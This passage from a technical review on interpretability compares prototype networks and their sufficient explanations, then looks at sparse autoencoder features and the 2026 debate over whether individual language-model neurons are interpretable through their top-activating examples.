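The simplest version lists the $k$ most active prototypes with their activations. Every other prototype must then have an activation between zero and the lowest one listed. The list is sufficient if the original label still beats each rival label when the unlisted prototypes take the values in that range that most favour that rival. Otherwise, the method adds the next most active prototype and repeats the test.

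In the first penguin photograph, the royal's beak is not sufficient alone. The other prototypes could be as active as 8, and in the worst case the emperor would win by 216 to 120. Adding the second most active prototype, the emperor's neck patch at 3, limits all the others to 3. The worst case is then:

- Emperor: 10 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 81
- Royal: 5 × 3 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 0 = 95

The label "royal penguin" is now certain. The prototype that completes the explanation counts in favour of the other species, but it is included because it puts a limit on all the prototypes the user isn't shown.

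On real datasets, such lists are usually much longer than the ten prototypes that ProtoPNet normally displays. Soria and colleagues report these averages:

| Dataset | All images | Correctly classified | Wrongly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 8.8 | 8.8 | none sampled |
| Stanford Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Oxford Pets | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |

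A person is unlikely to compare 239 pairs of bird parts. The number of pairs may still be useful, because wrong predictions needed more of them, and Soria and colleagues suggest using it as a sign of uncertainty. A sufficient explanation guarantees what the network will answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

They also tried to shorten the explanations by using the distances between prototypes. If a patch is at distance 1 from one prototype, and that prototype is at distance 5 from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 from the second. These explanations list pairs of patches and prototypes, and averaged about 671 pairs for correctly classified birds.

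The lists are long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of activations that the listed facts allow, including many that no real photograph would produce. Davoodi and colleagues used a weaker test, which keeps only the most active prototypes for one image, ignores the rest and checks whether the label changes. The royal's beak passes this test on its own, by 80 to 0. On the bird dataset, ProtoPNet could often reach the same decision with relatively few prototypes. ProtoPool, a design in which species share prototypes, kept only 12% of its decisions with ten prototypes, and 39% with 100 of its 202. Ten examples may therefore be a fair summary of a ProtoPNet decision, though they rarely guarantee it, but they are not a fair summary of a ProtoPool decision.

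### What newer designs fix

Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L_2*, extended the guarantee to other designs and compared them on the bird dataset. The last column gives the average number of most active prototypes needed to guarantee the label:

| Design | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

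PIP-Net needs far fewer prototypes for two reasons. The similarity scores at each patch must add up to 1, so a high score for one prototype means low scores for the others. Its linear layer also has no negative weights, and most of its weights are zero, so few prototypes can affect the score for any one species. On this dataset, PIP-Net was 1.2 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet.

The improvement depends on the data. With a variant of the method suited to its sparse weights, PIP-Net needed on average 30 prototypes for pets and 103 for flowers, compared with 99 and 199 for ProtoPNet. Its accuracy was 0.6 percentage points lower on pets and 2.3 points lower on flowers. A shorter list doesn't make the matches easier to recognise. TesNet needs fewer prototypes than ProtoPNet and is more accurate, but people in the study by Davoodi and colleagues rejected more than half of its matches.

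*Engram Memory Network* (Kim and Ha, 2026) addresses the poor matches by comparing whole images instead of patches. The network stores 2,000 randomly chosen training images with their labels. Over 24 rounds, it adjusts each stored image's weight and mixes the stored images into its representation of the input. It derives the input's label from the weighted mix of stored labels and shows the user the three images with the largest weights.

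Kim and Ha tested whether these images resemble the input in detail. They trained networks to recognise 20 broad categories, such as trees, without using the labels for the five narrower categories in each, such as pines and oaks. The top example belonged to the same narrow category as the input 39.9% of the time, compared with 19.5% for the best earlier design. Picking a random image from the right broad category would score about 20%, so the earlier design appears to have matched only the broad category.

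The closer matches came with lower accuracy on some datasets. The network reached 68.7% accuracy on birds, compared with 74.1% for ProtoViT, a prototype network based on transformers, although it was 8 points more accurate than ProtoViT on skin lesions. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, removing a training term that concentrates the weight on a few stored images raised accuracy from 96.7% to 97.4% but made the displayed images slightly less similar to the input. Kim and Ha measured similarity with automatic scores rather than human ratings. Their comparison with ProtoPNet on birds is also doubtful, because they report 22.4% accuracy for it, while Chen and colleagues' individual networks reached 73% to 76% on uncropped photographs.

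Automatic benchmarks make such comparisons easier, but they can miss the main fault and give a good score to a network whose matches look absurd to people. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, introduce ProtoScore, designed mainly for time series such as sensor readings. It averages nine scores, including one for whether repeated training runs produce the same prototypes. Most of its measurements concern the network's internal vectors. Monke and colleagues leave out whether the prototypes agree with what people already know, because only user studies can test that.

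### From images to language

Chen and colleagues mention that Ming and colleagues adapted the idea to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. A large language model is a much harder case because it has far more possible outputs. The image classifiers above have at most 200 categories, while Llama 3 selects each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000. ProtoPNet uses ten prototypes per category, and ten per token would be 1.28 million. If each prototype had 4,096 numbers, the width of the 8-billion-parameter model, they would add about 5.2 billion parameters.

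Sharing prototypes between tokens could reduce the number of prototypes needed. ProtoPool, for example, uses 202 prototypes for 200 bird species. But each of its decisions depends on many prototypes, so sharing could make each explanation longer. A language model also makes a new choice at every token, so even with ten prototypes per choice, a 100-token answer would come with 1,000 examples to read.

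## How far the method works on large language models

Prototypes would take up an impractical amount of space in a large language model, so researchers usually explain its outputs by finding the examples that most strongly activate units it already has. For years, neurons looked like poor candidates because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. Many researchers searched for examples of sparse autoencoder features instead. In October and November 2026, several studies argued that the field had abandoned neurons too soon.

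### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things, like the image unit that responded to both dog faces and arrays of dots. One possible explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemanticity is an observation that could have other explanations.

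Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates the idea with five concepts in two neurons. In the version below, each concept has its own pair of activations, which can be negative:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Heart | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Eye | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Key | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's pair and adds the results. An image of a dog scores 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "key", and −0.81 for "heart" and "eye". If the later layer ignores scores of 0.31 or less, it detects only the dog.

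This works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. An image with both a dog and a heart gives activations of 0.19 and 0.59, which score 0.62 for "apple" and only 0.19 for "dog" and "heart", so the network wrongly detects an apple. With more neurons, the concepts interfere less. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016, compared with 0.31 for neighbouring concepts here. Astral Codex Ten describes a network that Anthropic researchers trained to remember 400 features with only 30 neurons.

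An image of a key shows why superposition would make top examples a poor guide. Neuron 2 contributes 0.90 of the key's score of 1, and neuron 1 contributes the other 0.10. But the apple activates neuron 2 most and the dog activates neuron 1 most, so neither neuron's top example shows a key. A list of neuron 2's most negative activations would start with a key, but a user couldn't tell from it that the neuron also helps to represent apples, hearts and eyes.

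A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and only two concepts, with "dog" stored as (0.8, 0.6) and "car" as (−0.6, 0.8). Neuron 2 responds to both dogs and cars, even though each concept could have its own neuron. The concepts don't interfere, because their dot product is 0.8 × −0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. A neuron that responds to two things is therefore weak evidence that the network has more concepts than neurons.

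### Searching for examples of learned features

If a network represents concepts as directions, one can look for the directions and search for examples of those. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations, $x$, from a small number of active features:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat x = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, the weights $e_i$ and constant $b_i$ determine when it is active, and $d_i$ is the direction it stands for. The list $c$ is the same for every input. Training reduces

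$$L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so that only a few are active at a time. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder could have five features, each with its concept's pair as $e_i$ and −0.31 as $b_i$. The image of a dog would then activate the dog feature at 0.69 and leave the other four at zero.

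The search for a top example stays the same, with $f_i(x)$ in place of the neuron's activation. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied this search to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the activations halfway through the model, and displayed examples from the 20 texts that most strongly activated a feature. For one feature, the examples were all about the Golden Gate Bridge.

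Besides looking at the strongest examples, Templeton and colleagues used another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's description fitted text on which the feature was active, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. They did this for four features they had picked for being easy to interpret. The autoencoders had trained only on text, but these features were also active on relevant pictures, so a top example from a text corpus shows only part of what can activate them.

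The comparison with neurons was the main argument for features in 2024. For 82% of the features, no neuron's activations correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. At a correlation of 0.3, a neuron accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature, so most features were clearly not duplicates of single neurons. Templeton and colleagues also inspected random samples of features and neurons, and the neurons looked less interpretable.

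That is a good reason to show a user a feature's example instead of a neuron's, at least if the neurons are like those in the sample. Features also make the choice easier, because fewer than 300 were active on an average token. But the 82% shows only that features and neurons divide up the model's activity differently, not which division better matches how the model computes its outputs. Templeton and colleagues say they lack rigorous methods for testing this.

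### What features cost

The autoencoder reconstructs the activations imperfectly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, its features explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% that no feature represents. If what mattered to the output is in that remainder, searching for examples that activate the features can't find it.

Many features also have no example to show because they are never active. Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it was inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features in the smallest autoencoder were dead, compared with 65%, or roughly 22 million, in the largest.

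Features can also split or merge unpredictably, according to *Literature Review*, a blog post about the study by Arora and colleagues. For example, one autoencoder might have a single feature for zebras, and a larger one might have separate features for zebras in zoos and zebras in the wild. The example a user sees then depends partly on the autoencoder's size.

Even perfect features would not make a model's connections easy to read. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains that features must share a limited number of dimensions when they pass information between layers. Two features that are never active together can therefore have a large weight between them, which looks important but does nothing useful. Anyone who picks a feature because of its weights should check that it contributed to the output being explained.

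Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether directions correspond to concepts at all. Hewitt trained a single vector that made language models do a different task at each of four strengths when added to their activations. In another experiment, two vectors each produced their own task, but adding them together produced an unrelated one. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show only that such vectors are possible, not that they are common. Each neuron also adds a varying amount of one fixed vector, so the results are a further reason to compare the neuron's activation on the top example with its activation on the user's input.

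### Mixtures that grow out of one pattern

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at the AI startup Goodfire and helped produce some of that evidence. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The new reading, as summarised in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), is that the neuron responds to a V shape that both contain.

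In another well-known case, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car detector's signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons, as superposition predicts. A network would do that only if later neurons could recover the signal, and Cammarata reports that none of them uses that combination of dog neurons.

He also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Across a 300-fold range of model sizes, neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones.

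Older networks may be harder to interpret. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that, in AlexNet, explanations based on neurons are less complete and less interpretable than those based on principal components, the combinations of neurons along which the activations vary most. This is consistent with Cammarata's result, because he attributes the messy neurons in early networks to their architecture.

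Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern during training and then adds related ones. One neuron in a language model detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

A single top example would be confusing here even though the neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture. If the user's text contains "do it yourself" and the top example contains some other word with "iy" in it, the user would see no connection. A sequence of top examples from different stages of training, like those Zeiler and Fergus followed, could show the step that links the two. It would also show the neuron's origin better than the final top example, which may reflect an offshoot that appeared long after the neuron took shape.

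Cammarata's most quoted figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts each gated neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job (often with minor related ones), about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The OpenAI project by Bills and colleagues, which Cammarata started, found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

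The 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as a single role. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories about other voyages and technologies of the time, such as steam engines. Some of its apparently unrelated activations came just before the word "boat". Cammarata's tool did not detect the connection because it used only the text before each activation.

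If a user asks why the model wrote about a steamship, the *Titanic* example is therefore relevant but too specific. This is a much smaller error than showing a dog to explain a key, and adding a few examples that activate the neuron less strongly would probably correct it.

### What Goodfire measured in one model

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed the essay with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token's activations to a few of them.

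The neurons have the same gated form as those in Llama 3, so each activation depends on two dot products. If the first is strongly positive, the gate is open and the activation is roughly the first times the second, so it has the sign of the second. If the first is strongly negative, the gate is nearly closed and the activation stays small.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how much the model's loss depends on its weaker activations. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in total. The researchers kept the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the probability the model gives a typical correct token would fall by about 6%.

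An average over ordinary text can hide greater damage to particular abilities, and the study deals with reasoning separately. Bringing back double-negative activations, where both products are negative, restores reasoning. These activations rarely appear in a list of top examples.

The study also finds that neurons in Qwen have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In ResNet-50, by contrast, the top 10% of images accounted for only about 31% of a channel's effect, though Oikarinen and Weng measured this in a different way. If language models generally follow the pattern in Qwen, a neuron's strong activations are much more representative of what it does than the image results suggest.

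The strongest activation is still an extreme case. Over 10 million tokens, it is one of 600,000 activations in the two tails. A random sample from the tails would better represent what the neuron does when it matters.

Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different jobs a neuron does in those strong activations. They grouped the activations by the neuron's role in the computation, and treated the topic of the text as secondary:

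1. For a strong activation, find which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used the result. Together these form a subcircuit.
2. Work out what the subcircuit does.
3. Cluster similar subcircuits. Each cluster is a "mode" of the neuron.

Most neurons had a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their effect. But Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes, so a top example about Colorado would be useless for explaining an output about a tornado. The remedy is to identify which mode was active on the user's input and take the example from that mode.

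A small number of modes is evidence for neurons only if other directions in the model have more. Otherwise, the method would be producing the simplicity. Szegedy and colleagues found that random mixtures of neurons had top images as coherent as those of single neurons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) list several methods that produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and argue that researchers should test every explanation against specific alternatives. Tigges and colleagues include random directions in their analysis as a baseline for this reason.

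Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in several ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the neuron is active in a passage or the passage is random text | 95% accuracy |
| Replace the neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from the description | Recovers 73% of the damage that could be recovered |
| Write new text that activates the neuron | Stronger than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

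The 95% figure is the easiest of the three to achieve, because random text is usually nothing like a neuron's examples. The test would be harder if it included text that resembles the examples but doesn't activate the neuron.

The result for simulation is more informative. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement would recover 8 of them. A score of 73% means that the predicted activations recover about 5.8. Unlike the correlation that Bills and colleagues used, this score rewards a description for correctly predicting the activations that affect the output. The score covers only strong activations, so a description with a high score may still be wrong about a weak activation on a user's input.

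The texts the agent wrote are also good evidence for the descriptions, since an agent that had misunderstood the neuron would be unlikely to write text that activates it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

### What a neuron adds to the output

All these descriptions start from the text that activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the model's output.

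A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the model's running list of numbers, so researchers can check which tokens that vector makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates how a small change at one layer affects what comes later. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) explains that the J-lens averages this effect over many tokens, some of which add noise. Its readings are therefore also estimates.

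One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about a password-cracking program (one is called John the Ripper) and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by topic, even though its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

The description that Choi and colleagues' system generated for this neuron doesn't mention "John". A user who asked who wrote the fourth Gospel might see a passage about cracking passwords and reasonably conclude that the explanation was broken. The same passage would make sense with the caption "this neuron makes 'John' more likely".

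An ordinary search for the highest activation would also fail on this neuron. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. Its positive activations occur only when the gate is closed and are probably small. The search would return those and miss every case in which the neuron promotes "John".

Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron has two different topics, but it does not count as a failure because it adds only one concept each time. A neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative would not count either. The 1% can't be compared directly with Cammarata's estimates, which concern how many jobs a neuron's pole has across all the text that activates it.

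Shone and Dunlap's definition is arguably more relevant to explaining a single output, because the user needs to know what the neuron added to that output. If their figure holds generally, that will nearly always be one thing. However, the top example can still come from a different situation in which the neuron activates.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This makes it reasonable to describe what a neuron adds without a separate method for each layer.

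Their results for facts support showing a single neuron less well. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An example from one of them could show the user something relevant, but the model would probably have given the same answer without that neuron, as it did in Shilov and colleagues' experiments on the word "an".

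Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful in practice in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons by their top passages, their automated descriptions and the J-lens, without training anything new. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Top examples can evidently help find a relevant neuron when one also knows what the neuron adds.

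### Larger models and other kinds of text

Goodfire has a commercial interest in this question. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest makes outside checks valuable, and they are becoming easier. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* (2026) announced in November that the site now covers 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

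One such check came from inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which extended the test of weak activations to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Instead of fixing the number of neurons, it fixed the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. These are the results for the dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

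| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The smallest Gemma 3 model kept 37.9% of roughly 37,000 neurons, and the largest kept 21.5% of about 1.3 million. The falling share suggests that each neuron in a larger model is more specialised, which would make it easier to describe, but with more neurons involved, each one accounts for less of what the model does with a token.

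If a user explains a token from the largest Gemma 3 model with a single neuron's example, that example covers only one of the roughly 286,000 neurons that the model needs for that token.

The test exaggerates the problem for a user with a narrower question, because it requires the model to preserve nearly all of its predictions. Arora and colleagues, for example, needed only about 200 neurons to account for the choice between "has" and "have". The test also ranks neurons by activation, and ranking them by contribution might have found smaller sets.

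The 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B leaves out the model's shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left this expert untouched, and when inneratom-ai counted its neurons too, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. By this measure the neurons are still sparse, but less so than the original figure implies.

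The router may also make experts' neurons look more selective than they are. A neuron in an expert only receives the tokens that the router sends there, so its top examples can resemble one another because the router has already sorted them. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by similarity instead of by the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. This check did not include the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

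To interpret a neuron's top example in a mixture-of-experts model, it would help to know what other tokens the router sends to the same expert. If most of the expert's tokens are in Python code, a top example in Python reveals little about the individual neuron.

Another objection is that the results depend on the text used to obtain them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that people need interpretability most when a model does something unexpected, so a method that works on familiar text may fail where it matters. The post suggests testing several kinds of unusual input:

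- patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch tokens", which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

BERT's neurons seemed to change their meaning from one corpus to another. This is a particularly serious concern for top examples, because the search corpus may contain nothing like an unusual prompt. The search would still return an example, and the user would have no sign that it was a bad match.

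The post also proposes that an explanation should tell people more about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does. To apply this standard to top examples, one could ask two groups to predict how a model will respond to small changes in a prompt, showing one group only the prompt and the other both the prompt and the neuron's top example. If the second group predicted no better than the first, the example would fail the standard.

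### What the two sides dispute

Researchers disagree mainly about why different things activate the same neuron. If the superposition account is right, the combination is largely arbitrary, and a top example reveals little about what else activates the neuron. If Cammarata is right that the things are usually related, the example is at least a clue to the others. Two months before Cammarata's essay, Turner and colleagues took it as established that neurons are polysemantic and that each contributes to several features depending on context. The "John" neuron fits parts of both accounts, since its two topics are unrelated but it adds the same token for both.

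The sides also disagree about how much of a model anyone can now understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes several critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives the public an unrealistic view, because researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture much. He also objects that it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

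These criticisms are mostly about understanding whole models, so someone could accept them all and still think that many individual neurons have clear top examples. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be correct, because someone could know what each neuron responds to and still know little about how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer. Cammarata says that his results are not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

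Templeton and colleagues, Cammarata, and Tigges and colleagues agree more about strong activations. They all describe units partly by the text that activates them most, but none of them treats that text as sufficient. They also find that many units are active for every token, including about 300 features in Claude 3 Sonnet and the 320 neurons per layer that Goodfire kept in Qwen. One example is therefore not enough to explain an output, whether the units are neurons or features.

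Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that over the past year Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from seeking a full account of a model's parts and towards work that can help with safety soon, such as finding out what a model was "thinking" when it misbehaved. Such an investigation starts from one output, so whether the neuron being examined is an exception matters more than the 90% figure. inneratom-ai plans to test that figure by labelling neurons, which should show how common the exceptions are.
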